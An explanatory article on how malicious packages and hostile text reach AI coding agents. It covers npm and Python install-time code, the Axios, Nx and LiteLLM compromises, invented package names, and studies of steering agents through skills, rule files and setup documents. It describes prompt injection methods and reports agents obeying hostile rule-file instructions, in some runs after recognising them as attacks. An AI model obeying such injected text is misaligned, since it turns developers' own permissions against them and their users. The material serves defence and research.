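# Malicious packages and tool outputs in AI agent pipelines: how they become executed code or instructions, and how to contain them

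## Where does outside material enter an agent's work?

A malicious package is published software that contains code meant to harm whoever installs or runs it. Such packages existed long before language models could write software, but AI agents have made the problem larger. An agent that builds a program may install dozens of packages that nobody inspects, and it also reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as error messages, web pages and documentation. Code in a package can do harm directly, while text does harm when the model mistakes an instruction in, for example, an error message for a request from its user and proposes the command it describes. In both cases, the attacker acts with permissions the agent was given for legitimate work.

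An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software lets the model call tools, such as a shell (the program that takes typed commands), and gives it the results. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, sort coding tools into six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete at level 0 to agents that start maintenance work on their own at level 5. Security changes most at levels 3 and 4. From level 3 the agent runs commands, tests and package installs instead of only proposing edits, so a flaw can reach the developer's machine or a build server. At level 4 a person reviews only the finished change and no longer approves each step. The levels describe how a developer uses a tool, so one developer can use a product at level 2 while another uses it at level 4.

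### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's agent follows. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with text, which is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message for the user.

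The model only proposes actions, and an ordinary program executes them under a user's account. On a laptop, that is normally the developer's account, with its files, saved logins and keys. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Settings can narrow this access. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Codex can run its shell tool in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network addresses and system functions that a process can reach. But as Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only Codex's built-in shell tool. Tools from other suppliers run outside it and must enforce their own limits.

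In Bolin's account, the prompt also keeps growing, because each one copies the previous one exactly and adds new material at the end. A sentence that came in with the second tool call is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless the harness has compressed the conversation into a summary, and even the summary may well keep it.

### Packages, build jobs and add-ons

Most programs consist largely of other people's code. For example, an online shop may use a package of date functions to print delivery dates in different languages. That package is a direct dependency of the shop. If it needs a package of time-zone tables, the second package is an indirect dependency, which the shop's developer didn't choose and may not know about. Both packages come from a registry, a public service that distributes packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.

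A package manager fetches packages and writes a lockfile. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, this file describes the exact tree of packages that an installation produced. For each package, it records the version, the source and a hash, which is a fingerprint that changes if the contents change. It also marks packages that have an install script, which is code that the package manager runs automatically during installation.

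A build job is one automated run on a build service, with its own permissions. Typically, someone proposes a change to the shop, and the service starts a clean machine, installs the dependencies and runs the tests. Some jobs also receive secrets, such as a token for publishing a new version on npm. A privileged job is one that holds credentials to release, deploy or change the project. A build output is anything a job leaves for others to use, such as a compiled program, a published package, or a cache entry that saves the next job some downloading. A downstream consumer is a later job, program or person that uses that output.

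Agents also have add-ons. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data sources and tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Bolin's example is a weather server that takes a latitude and a longitude and returns a forecast. A skill is a package of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts and dependencies. One might contain a guide to writing a company's release notes and a script that collects the recent changes. Claude Code reads only the short descriptions of skills when a session starts and loads a skill's full text when it uses that skill. A plugin is an installable bundle that may contain skills, commands, MCP server settings and hooks. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as after every file edit. A database company might publish a plugin that contains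 a server for running queries and a skill on how to write them.

These add-ons bring in text even before the agent uses them, because the model has to read a description of each tool to choose among them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious MCP server can obtain private data by hiding instructions in those descriptions. Bolin mentions that an MCP server can also change the list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

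### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Prompt injection is text from an outside party that a model treats as an instruction from its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains this weakness by comparing it with SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and on a badly built website, a visitor could type a fragment of it into a form and the database would execute it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command.

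A language model has no separate channel for instructions. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including both the user's request and the contents of a web page. Jha and colleagues note that a coding agent's context likewise holds the developer's wishes, retrieved files and tool output as one sequence, with no enforced separation. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may comply.

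Harnesses do mark up the sequence. Codex, for example, gives each message in the initial prompt a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. This marking helps, as does training models to put real instructions first, but David C sees all such methods as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is. His argument is based on how the models work, not on measurements, but it is a good reason not to rely on the model alone for a system's safety.

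Software work makes the distinction even harder because legitimate project files are full of instructions. In Bolin's walk-through, a user asks for a diagram in the project's README, the introductory file that most projects have. When the agent reads the file, the output includes a legitimate command for installing Codex near the top. An agent has to follow some of the instructions in files to be useful for setting up a project, but if it followed all of them, whoever wrote the files could control it.

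### Three crossings

Outside material gains an agent's privileges, or greater ones, by three routes, and a defence that blocks one may not block the others.

The simplest route is direct execution, in which a machine runs code that came from outside, such as a package's install script or a function that a test calls. The code runs whether or not the model has read it, so the model's resistance to manipulation hardly matters. The risk depends on which code arrives and what the process running it can access.

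Text in a web page or an error message can also become a command through the model, which reads the text and proposes a tool call that the harness then executes. The attacker may need to change only a detail of the call, such as a package name or the address in a request. A draft on MCP security submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, warns that anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the parameters of its tool calls. It therefore requires servers to treat every such parameter as untrusted.

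The remaining route is a trusted build output. A job with few permissions processes outside material and saves an output, such as an entry in a shared build cache. A privileged job later uses that output as if the project's maintainers had made it. The weakness is in the handover between the jobs, so no model needs to be involved at that point.

An attack can use several of these routes in sequence. For example, a line of text can lead the agent to install a package, the package's code then alters a build output, and a release job ships the result. Jha and colleagues describe a general pattern in which data or authority that an attacker has corrupted at one boundary passes to the next, where the receiving component trusts it again.

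### A failing test

Suppose the test of the online shop's delivery dates starts failing, and a developer asks an agent on a laptop to fix it. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code might respond to such a request by running the tests, reading the error output, searching for the relevant files, reading and editing them, and running the tests again. Here the error points to an outdated date package, so the agent also searches the web for the error message and installs a newer version of the package. It then pushes the change to the build service, where one job tests it and another later releases the shop's code as a package.

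| Moment | Outside material | Who could have written it | How it crosses | Whose privileges apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session starts | Project instruction files; descriptions of skills and MCP tools | Contributors to the project; publishers of the add-ons | The model reads it | The developer's, through any command the model proposes |
| The agent runs the tests | Test files and the code of installed dependencies | Contributors; maintainers of every direct and indirect dependency | The machine executes it | The developer's |
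| The agent reads the error output | Error messages and logs | The same people, and anyone whose data the tests load | The model reads it | The developer's, through a proposed command |
| The agent reads source files | Code comments, the README | Past and present contributors | The model reads it | The developer's, through a proposed command |
| The agent looks up the error | A web page or a comment on a bug report | Anyone who can post there | The model reads it | The developer's, through a proposed command |
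| The agent installs the newer version | The package and whatever it depends on | Their maintainers, or someone who has taken over a maintainer's account | The machine executes it, if install scripts may run | The developer's |
| The agent runs the tests again | The new version's code | The same maintainers or intruder | The machine executes it | The developer's |
| The test job runs | The changed project with its dependencies | Everyone above whose code or text shaped the change | The machine executes it | The test job's |
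| The release job runs | A cache entry or compiled file from the test job | Anyone whose code ran in the test job | The release job trusts it | The release job's, including its publishing token |

The developer typed one sentence, but material from perhaps several hundred strangers affected what followed. Approval prompts catch less of this than one might expect. In manual mode, Claude Code would ask before running the tests, but the developer would see only the name of the test command, which stays the same when a new dependency changes the code it runs. Anthropic's guide gives the test command as an example of something trusted enough to allow without asking. Outside material can also enter through the agent's edits. If a misleading comment leads the model to write a harmful line into the shop's code, that line reaches the test job as the developer's own work.

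An MCP server changes the entry in the last column. If the agent reads bug reports through a server that has its own login to the project's issue tracker, a malicious comment can lead the agent to take actions with that login, including ones the developer's laptop could not perform directly.

An attacker can plant this material without breaking into the laptop, by publishing a package or commenting on a public bug report. The agent then fetches it as part of its normal work. Jha and colleagues call such attackers external adversaries, meaning people who have no legitimate access to the system or the project and act through the files and messages an agent takes in.

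### What attackers are after

Attackers usually want credentials. Socket, which has a commercial interest because it sells protection against malicious packages, wrote in July 2026 that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 had run at install time. That claim is about when the code ran, not how often attackers sought credentials, but it fits the table above, because a package installed on a developer's laptop is on the same machine as the developer's keys. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in the same month that version 12 of npm no longer runs the install scripts of dependencies unless the user allows them. Code in a package can still run later, when a program or a test loads it.

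Attackers also want persistence, a foothold that outlasts the session. On an ordinary machine, that could be a program that restarts with the computer, but with an agent it can be plain text. Chu describes a web document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later.

The ability to publish is more useful to an attacker than either, because it lets them reach many victims through one. A worm, which is a program that spreads by itself, can move through a registry by using a stolen token to release infected versions of the victim's own packages to everyone who depends on them. From around January 2027, GitHub expects to stop tokens that skip two-factor authentication from publishing packages directly. These tokens will still be able to submit a package for release, but a person will have to approve it before it becomes public.

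## What runs when an agent installs a package?

When the agent in the online shop installs a newer date package, the command finishes in a few seconds and prints a line or two. Meanwhile, the package manager may run programs by several authors under the developer's account. Whether it does depends on the package manager, its version and how each author packaged the code. Code that doesn't run during installation often runs soon after, when the agent reruns the tests.

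### An npm installation, step by step

npm first works out which packages and versions it needs. It reads the project's own list of dependencies, looks up what each of those depends on, and continues until the tree is complete. If the lockfile already fixes a version, npm uses that one. Otherwise it picks a version within the range that the project accepts. According to npm's *Config*, that range is loose by default, so a project that adds version 1.2.3 of a package will also accept later minor upgrades. None of the packages' code runs at this point.

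npm then downloads each package as an archive, checks its hash and unpacks it into the project's node_modules folder. This is still only copying. The hash check catches an archive that has changed since npm wrote the lockfile. It is no help with a new version that an attacker has published on the registry, because the registry supplies a matching hash for that too.

Install scripts give the package author's code its first chance to run. A package can define up to three, which npm runs in the order preinstall, install, postinstall. npm's *scripts* notes that a script can start any kind of executable file, not just JavaScript, because npm passes each script to the system's shell. If a package has no preinstall or install script but contains a file of build instructions for C or C++ code, npm compiles that code by default. All of this runs with the privileges of the account that ran npm, which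 on the shop developer's laptop is the developer's own. When an administrator account runs npm, as often happens in containers, npm runs the scripts as the account that owns the working directory, which in a container may well be the administrator too.

When a program imports an installed JavaScript package, the code at the top level of the package's main file runs immediately, before the program calls any of the package's functions. In the shop, the test run is the first to import the package, so this code runs with the privileges of the test process.

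A package fetched from a git address (the address of a source code repository, rather than a name on the registry) arrives as source, so npm may have to build it first. If the package has a script named "prepare", npm installs the package's dependencies, including the tools that only its developers need, and then runs the script. One git address can therefore bring in a second tree of packages. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warned that a configuration file inside a git dependency could change which program npm started as "git", and so run code even when the user had disabled scripts. This included git dependencies deeper in the tree, which the user had never chosen.

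### What the agent sees

The harness gives the model whatever the install command prints. By default, npm runs install scripts in the background and keeps their output separate from its own, so the model usually reads little more than the number of packages added. A setting makes npm show the scripts' output, but that output contains only what the package's author chose to print. The model could read a package's code before running it, but in practice one install command downloads the code and runs it without a pause.

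Durnas, who writes for the security company Aikido, explains that any package in the dependency tree can define install scripts. Carefully reading the package the agent asked for would therefore not be enough.

The compromise of Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, depended on this. According to Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise*, Axios has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. The lead maintainer's account of the attack, which Openwall (2026) reproduces in part, starts about two weeks before the malicious release. The attackers impersonated a company's staff, set up a fake Slack workspace and held a video meeting. They eventually got remote-control malware onto his computer and took his npm credentials from it.

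On March 31, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Axios. Endor Labs compared one of them with the previous clean release and found that only the package's description file differed, so an agent that inspected every line of code in Axios would have found nothing wrong. The attackers had added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose name imitates that of a well-known encryption package. None of the 86 files in Axios loaded it. The attackers included it so that npm would install it and run its install script, which downloaded a program for controlling the machine remotely.

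The malicious versions were available for about three hours. Datadog Security Labs notes that the registry listed one of them as the latest version during that time, so anyone who requested Axios without giving a version number received it. United Nations University's *When trust becomes a weapon* reports that the description file the malware left behind looked clean, with no trace of an install script, and that npm's audit command did not reveal the compromise. A model that checked the folder after installation could reasonably have reported that nothing was wrong.

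### What attackers do with an install script

The Nx compromise of August 2025 shows how much a script can take from a developer's machine. Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, with 4.6 million weekly downloads according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). On August 26, someone published malicious versions, probably using a stolen npm token. The versions stayed up for just over five hours, according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025). A postinstall script searched the machine for cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, and the private keys developers use to log in to servers.

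Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* describes how the script also asked the command-line tools of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q to locate the files it wanted, if it found them on the machine. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools for reconnaissance and theft, while Gooding and colleagues call it one of the first. A coding agent normally takes its instructions from the command line, so a request that malware enters there looks like a request from the user. Using these tools gave the malware no new permissions, because ordinary code running under the same account could have searched the same files. But the case shows that directly executed code can also send instructions to a model, by starting an agent already on the machine.

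The script then used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's name and uploaded the results there. Two days later, attackers used the stolen tokens to make some victims' private repositories public, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. Safety's timeline also records that an Nx extension for a popular code editor had been installing the malicious versions automatically, so some victims had not typed an install command.

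In 2025, the npm worm Shai-Hulud used this kind of theft to spread. Durnas reports that it exploited postinstall scripts, as the Nx malware had. The script collects credentials on each machine it reaches. If they include an npm publishing token, the worm uses it to infect the victim's own packages, and the users of those packages become the next victims.

GitHub describes the same cycle in its review of the past year's attacks and reports that such malware reached hundreds of open source projects across several campaigns, including Shai-Hulud. Robert, on a personal blog, also attributes the compromise of dozens of packages from AntV, a family of charting libraries, to Shai-Hulud. There the worm stole secrets from machines running build jobs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. Robert also lists a June 17, 2026, attack that produced more than 286 malicious versions across 57 packages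 of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents.

According to GitHub's analysis, the attackers preferred install scripts because they did not want to wait until somebody ran a program that used the package.

### A Python installation, step by step

Python's main package installers are pip, the standard tool, and uv, which is newer and faster. Like npm, both start by finding compatible package versions. The next step depends on each package's format. A wheel is a prebuilt archive, so the installer only has to copy its files into Python's package folder. Wheels have no equivalent of npm's postinstall script, so none of the author's code runs at that stage.

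A source distribution is different, because the installer has to build it first. The package's author supplies the build code, often in a file named setup.py, and it runs with the privileges of whoever started the installation. If a source distribution doesn't state its dependencies in a fixed form, the installer has to run build code to learn what they are, so even working out which versions to install can execute the author's code. The installer also fetches any build tools the package requests, and these are packages too. By default, pip builds in an "isolated" environment, which separates the build tools from the project's other packages but doesn't restrict which files the build code can read or where it can send data. A package from a git address always comes as source, so the installer has to build it too.

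Importing a Python package executes its code, much as in JavaScript. The Python interpreter (the program that runs Python code) also reads any .pth files in its package folder when it starts. These files normally list more folders to search for packages, but they can also contain code, which the interpreter executes immediately. If an installed wheel includes a .pth file containing code, that code runs every time Python starts in that environment, whether or not the program uses the package.

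### LiteLLM and the start-up file

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM, a Python library for calling many companies' language models in the same way, on March 24, 2026, used such a file. They released two malicious versions on PyPI, which ran their code at different moments. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the credential stealer in version 1.82.7 was inside one of LiteLLM's own files, so it ran only when a program imported that part of the library. Version 1.82.8 carried a .pth file instead.

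Willison writes that installing LiteLLM 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the stealer. Strictly speaking, installation put the malicious file in place and the next start of Python ran it, but on a developer's machine the delay makes hardly any difference. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, both pip and the background program a code editor uses to check Python files could set it off. An agent that installed the package and then decided not to use it would probably still have run the stealer with its next Python command.

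pip's integrity check did not catch the file. The wheel listed it in its own inventory with a correct hash, and the attackers had published the release with LiteLLM's real credentials. They had obtained those credentials through Trivy, a security scanner. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) explains that LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy and also held the project's PyPI credentials, so a compromised Trivy could reach them.

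FutureSearch, the company that first reported the LiteLLM compromise to PyPI, noticed it because an MCP plugin running in the code editor Cursor had brought in the package as an indirect dependency. The malicious start-up file had a bug that made it launch copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory. Without that bug, nothing visible would have happened. PyPI quarantined the package within a few hours.

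### What package managers run by default today

In an older blog post, *Package install scripts vulnerability*, npm argued that the usefulness of install scripts outweighed the risk of worms. It reversed that judgement with npm 12 in July 2026. Its main competitor, pnpm, stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, according to Robert's reading of the registry's timestamps.

| Package manager | Default for install-time code | How to change it |
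|---|---|---|
| npm 11 and earlier | Runs all install scripts and builds | One setting turns all scripts off |
| npm 12 | Skips dependencies' scripts and builds; refuses packages from git addresses and other web addresses | The project lists the packages it allows |
| pnpm 11 | Stops with an error if a package outside the project's list has a build script | The project lists the packages it allows |
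| pip | Uses a wheel if one fits; otherwise runs the package's build code | The "only-binary" option refuses to build |
| uv | Uses a wheel if one fits; otherwise runs the package's build code | The "no-build" option refuses to build |

The npm 12 default blocks more than the three named scripts. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), it also blocks the implicit compilation of C and C++ code and the "prepare" scripts of git dependencies. Packages from local folders and local archive files still install as before, but their scripts need approval too. Machines with an older npm don't get these protections, and an agent uses whichever version is installed.

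npm and pnpm treat an unapproved script differently. pnpm 11 fails the installation, as Nesbitt (2026), in *Install script allowlists*, reports. npm skips the script, completes the installation and ends with a list of the packages affected. For an agent, pnpm's error is harder to overlook, while npm's behaviour is likely to cause trouble later on.

Python has had no comparable change. By default, pip and uv can still build packages from source. Both have an option to prevent this, but a project that uses it can't install packages published only as source. The option wouldn't have stopped the malicious LiteLLM release, because that was a wheel, which installs without a build step.

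### What breaks when install scripts are off

Some install scripts are necessary. According to npm's guidance, the only valid use of an install or preinstall script is to compile code for the specific machine it will run on. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 and install scripts (allowScripts)* lists sharp, an image-processing package, as one that needs its script. If npm skips the script, the installation appears to succeed, and the problem only shows up when a program tries to load the missing part. Many packages avoid this by publishing a compiled version for each type of machine.

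An agent is likely to encounter a skipped install script as a confusing error during a test run. It may then find npm's list of skipped scripts, along with a command that approves them all at once. That command fixes the build but also permits every unreviewed script, which largely restores the old default for this project. Approving specific packages is safer. npm ties each approval to the installed version, so a later hijacked release would need a new approval. With some older lockfiles, npm can't verify the version, so it approves the package by name alone and gives a warning. npm stores approvals in package.json, where a reviewer can see whether an agent has added any.

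### What remains open

Turning off install scripts would have stopped the Axios malware, since no project had a reason to approve plain-crypto-js. It would also have stopped the postinstall script in Nx, unless a project had already allowed Nx to run scripts for any version. It doesn't stop code that runs when a package is imported, as npm acknowledged in its post defending install scripts. The attackers who controlled the Axios account could have put their code into Axios itself, as LiteLLM's attackers did with version 1.82.7. Checkmarx, which sells security tools, expects attackers to move from install time to runtime for this reason.

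The new default gives people more time to catch malware before it runs. A developer might install a package on Monday and first run it on Thursday, by which time someone may have noticed the malware and removed it from the registry. The compromised releases of Nx, Axios and LiteLLM were all available for only hours. This helps an agent much less, because it usually runs the tests straight after installing. The agent in the online shop might import a package ten seconds after installing it.

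Some commands also run a package's code on purpose. For example, npx downloads a package if necessary and runs it as a program, which is how many MCP servers start. Blocking install scripts doesn't stop that program from running. npm 12's allowlist also applies only to dependencies, not to the project in which someone runs the install command. If a user asks an agent to try out a stranger's repository and the agent starts with a plain install command, the repository's own install scripts run. A stricter setting turns off every install script, but an explicit test command still runs the project's test script, and the agent usually runs the tests next.

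## How does an agent come to choose a malicious package?

Users of Axios and LiteLLM had chosen the right packages, which attackers then took over. An agent can also choose the wrong package. A model may invent a plausible package name that an attacker has already registered, or pick a real package that an attacker designed to appeal to coding models. It may also follow hostile text, such as a doctored setup guide, to a package it would not otherwise have used. Researchers have measured invented names and hostile text in some detail, but they have much less evidence about packages designed to appeal to models.

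### Invented names

A language model produces a package name by predicting likely text, so it sometimes writes a name that follows a registry's naming conventions but doesn't belong to any package. Researchers call this package hallucination. The mistake is usually harmless, because the package manager reports that the package doesn't exist. But an attacker can put programming questions to several models, collect the names they invent and register malicious packages under those names. The next time a model invents one of them, the install command succeeds. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this slopsquatting in April 2025. Registering the names is free, and Churilov (2026) estimates in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that collecting them on the scale of his study would cost about $1,160 in model fees.

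In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models recommended a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli, which is actually the name of a command. He uploaded an empty package under that name, and it received over 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated copying and scanning also count as downloads, so the number of people misled was probably much smaller.

Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large measurement of invented package names at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43 percent of the names came back in all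 ten runs. This repetition makes the attack practical, because an attacker needs the model to make the same mistake for the next user.

Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. In November he checked the resulting names against the live registries.

| Model | Invented share of package names | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
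| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% |

The best of these models has about the same hallucination rate as the best one from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.6 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, no longer does noticeably worse than the others. Smaller open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7 percent for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters.

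Such figures depend heavily on what researchers count as a package. Some Python packages have different names for installation and use in code (a programmer installs scikit-learn but imports sklearn). Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct import names as invented packages. Correcting these and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The average for the smaller models would have been 32.3 percent if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python as invented packages.

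All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. Attackers can't register some of these names. Four belong to a part of npm where only the Ember project can publish, and PyPI blocks some names too.

So far, few people seem to register the package names that models invent. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months, and in that time 25 of all 2,282 invented names were registered. Names on the public list were no more likely to be registered than unpublished ones, although the experiment could have detected only a large effect. One of the new packages carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. He also found that the models still suggest at least 23 names under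 which attackers had published malware that the registries had already removed. Those attackers didn't necessarily get the names from a model, since some could have been ordinary misspellings.

### When the agent can look the name up

The models Churilov tested answered without tools, whereas an agent can query the registry before it installs anything. Adding relevant material to the prompt, known as retrieval, cut the rate for the smaller models from 24.7 to 11.5 percent. The two averages come from different numbers of generated package names, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

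In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) studied how two current agents choose dependencies, using 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a package. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the Java tasks, Opus queried the central registry before listing its dependencies in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14. In the Python and JavaScript tasks, the agents mostly used commands that consult the registry anyway. Sharma and colleagues found that Opus declared outdated versions in 29 percent of runs and DeepSeek in 39 percent, but they did not report how often the agents invented package names.

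A small test in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) comes closer. The test project used Celery, a Python package for background tasks, but its documentation didn't name the package. All seven models tested worked out the right name in every run, but Celery is well known, so the result may not hold for obscure packages. It is still unclear how often current agents invent names when they can use the registry.

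Even a reliable lookup shows only whether a package exists, so it can't flag an invented name once an attacker has registered it. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that blocks packages missing from the registry, but it would let such a package through. The agent would need other evidence, such as the package's age or publisher, and checks based on that evidence can also be wrong.

An agent can also choose a package name that an earlier model invented, by following written instructions that contain it. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido described one such name, react-codeshift, which blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It appeared in skills that a model had written and people had copied between repositories, and the skills told agents to run the package with npx. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could.

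### Packages built to appeal to models

An attacker can publish a package with a fitting name, working functions and thorough documentation, without relying on a model to make a mistake. Such a package may look like the best choice for a task, and an agent that searches for a library may never compare it with what experienced developers use.

The security company ReversingLabs investigated a campaign of this kind and named it PromptMink. The attackers published packages in two layers. The outer package offers useful functions for cryptocurrency software and contains no malicious code, but it depends on an inner package that does. As with the hijacked Axios, an agent that reads only the outer package's code finds nothing wrong. If a registry removes the inner package, the attackers can replace it and keep the outer package, along with any reputation it has gained.

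ReversingLabs also found a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that added a package from the campaign and listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Coding agents often add a co-author line to the commit's description automatically, but a person can also type one. If the line is genuine, Claude helped prepare a change that brought the malware into a project. We can't tell from the line whether Claude found the package or the developer asked for it by name, or whether the package's documentation influenced the choice. To find out, investigators would need the session's transcript, including the user's request and any search results the model read.

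One commit also can't show how often this approach works. An experiment could offer agents several packages with the same functions and vary only the documentation. If the agents consistently chose the better-documented package, that would be good evidence that attackers can attract agents this way.

### Steering through skills

An attacker can use hostile text to steer an agent to a malicious package, rather than rely on the agent to find it. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack it calls Dependency Steering, in which a skill leads a model to a package the attacker chose. The attacker can publish a skill and register a package, but can't change the model, the registry or the user's request. A user loads the skill and later asks for ordinary code, such as a program that makes web requests. The attack succeeds if the attacker's package appears among the imports,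 install commands or listed dependencies in the answer.

The researchers first added a plain recommendation for a package called awesome_request to a harmless skill. The largest of their five models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, used it in 87.5 percent of answers about tasks involving long-popular packages, compared with only 7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then had another model write passages in the style of a company security policy, test them and reuse the approaches that worked. On the same kind of task, the share of answers using the recommended package then ranged from 35 percent for Phi-4-mini to 100 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. On popular questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, it ranged from 21 to 62 percent.

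These rates come from a setting that favoured the attacker, because the researchers had switched off the part of their method that rewards inconspicuous wording and penalises naming the package openly. When they removed the name from the skill or obscured it heavily, success fell to zero. Someone who reads a skill and looks up each package it mentions would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the attack. All five models were open models that only wrote code, so the experiment didn't show whether a commercial agent would go on to install the package. Skills can also do harm in other ways, such as through the scripts they carry.

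### Steering through rule files

In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested complete agents. A rule file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains standing instructions that a coding agent loads when it starts work on a project. Writing a good one takes effort, so developers often download one shared by others. The attacker adds a passage to the shared file that tells the agent to replace a common package with the attacker's own. The attacker doesn't know which agent or model the victim will use, or for what task.

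To find effective wording, the researchers tried passages on a simulated agent and had a model analyse why each attempt failed. They then ran the attack on eight agent products, using 13 models in total, always with confirmation prompts switched off. The substitute packages, hosted on a private copy of PyPI, worked like the originals but printed a harmless message. The researchers counted an attack as a full success only if the agent's finished code ran and called the substitute.

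With five open models in an agent called OpenHands, the attack's full success rate averaged 68 percent. The researchers then used a passage developed against one of these setups on commercial agents. It succeeded in 66 to 98 percent of tasks in Cursor, depending on the model and the package, and in 31 to 58 percent of tasks in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers read Claude Code's transcripts for all 87 tasks that involved the numerical package NumPy. The attack succeeded in 27 of them. In 22 of those, the model repeated the hostile rule and followed it as project policy, and in three it recognised the rule as an attack but obeyed anyway. The attack failed in the other 60 tasks, but only 16 of those failed because the model was suspicious. In 33 of the failed attacks, the agent tried to import the substitute, found that it wasn't installed and went back to NumPy. Those runs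 were safe because the agent didn't try to install the missing package, so they are weak evidence of its judgement.

Within the same agent product, more capable models were generally easier to steer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models following instructions more faithfully, so a better model may not solve the problem. The attack was much less effective on 43 tasks that required changes across several files of an existing project, fully succeeding in only 16 percent. Much everyday agent work is closer to these tasks than to writing a short program from scratch, so the higher success rates probably overstate the risk in established projects.

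### Steering through setup documents

In Bagmar and Saraf's study, the attacker changes only a project's setup documents, such as its README or its list of required packages. The researchers told agents to read the project files, install all dependencies and check that the setup worked. They tested nine combinations of a model with one of four harnesses: Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor.

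The table shows how often four of these combinations avoided or flagged the attack before installing anything.

| What the attacker changed | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | Cursor, automatic model choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| A hyphen or dot in the name | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
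| An extra registry on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| An extra registry on the web | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| An extra registry, named only in the package list | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A version with known security flaws | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Agents were good at spotting a wrong package name but often missed a wrong source. Companies commonly run their own registries for private packages, so an extra registry in a README looks normal. In one scenario, the project needs a private package from such a registry, which also offers a fake, higher-numbered version of pytest, a common testing tool. Python's installer checks both the default registry and the extra one, then takes the higher version. The name pytest is correct, so checking only the spelling would not reveal the attack. All the Claude Code and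 Copilot combinations caught it in every run, while Cursor and the three Codex combinations mostly missed it.

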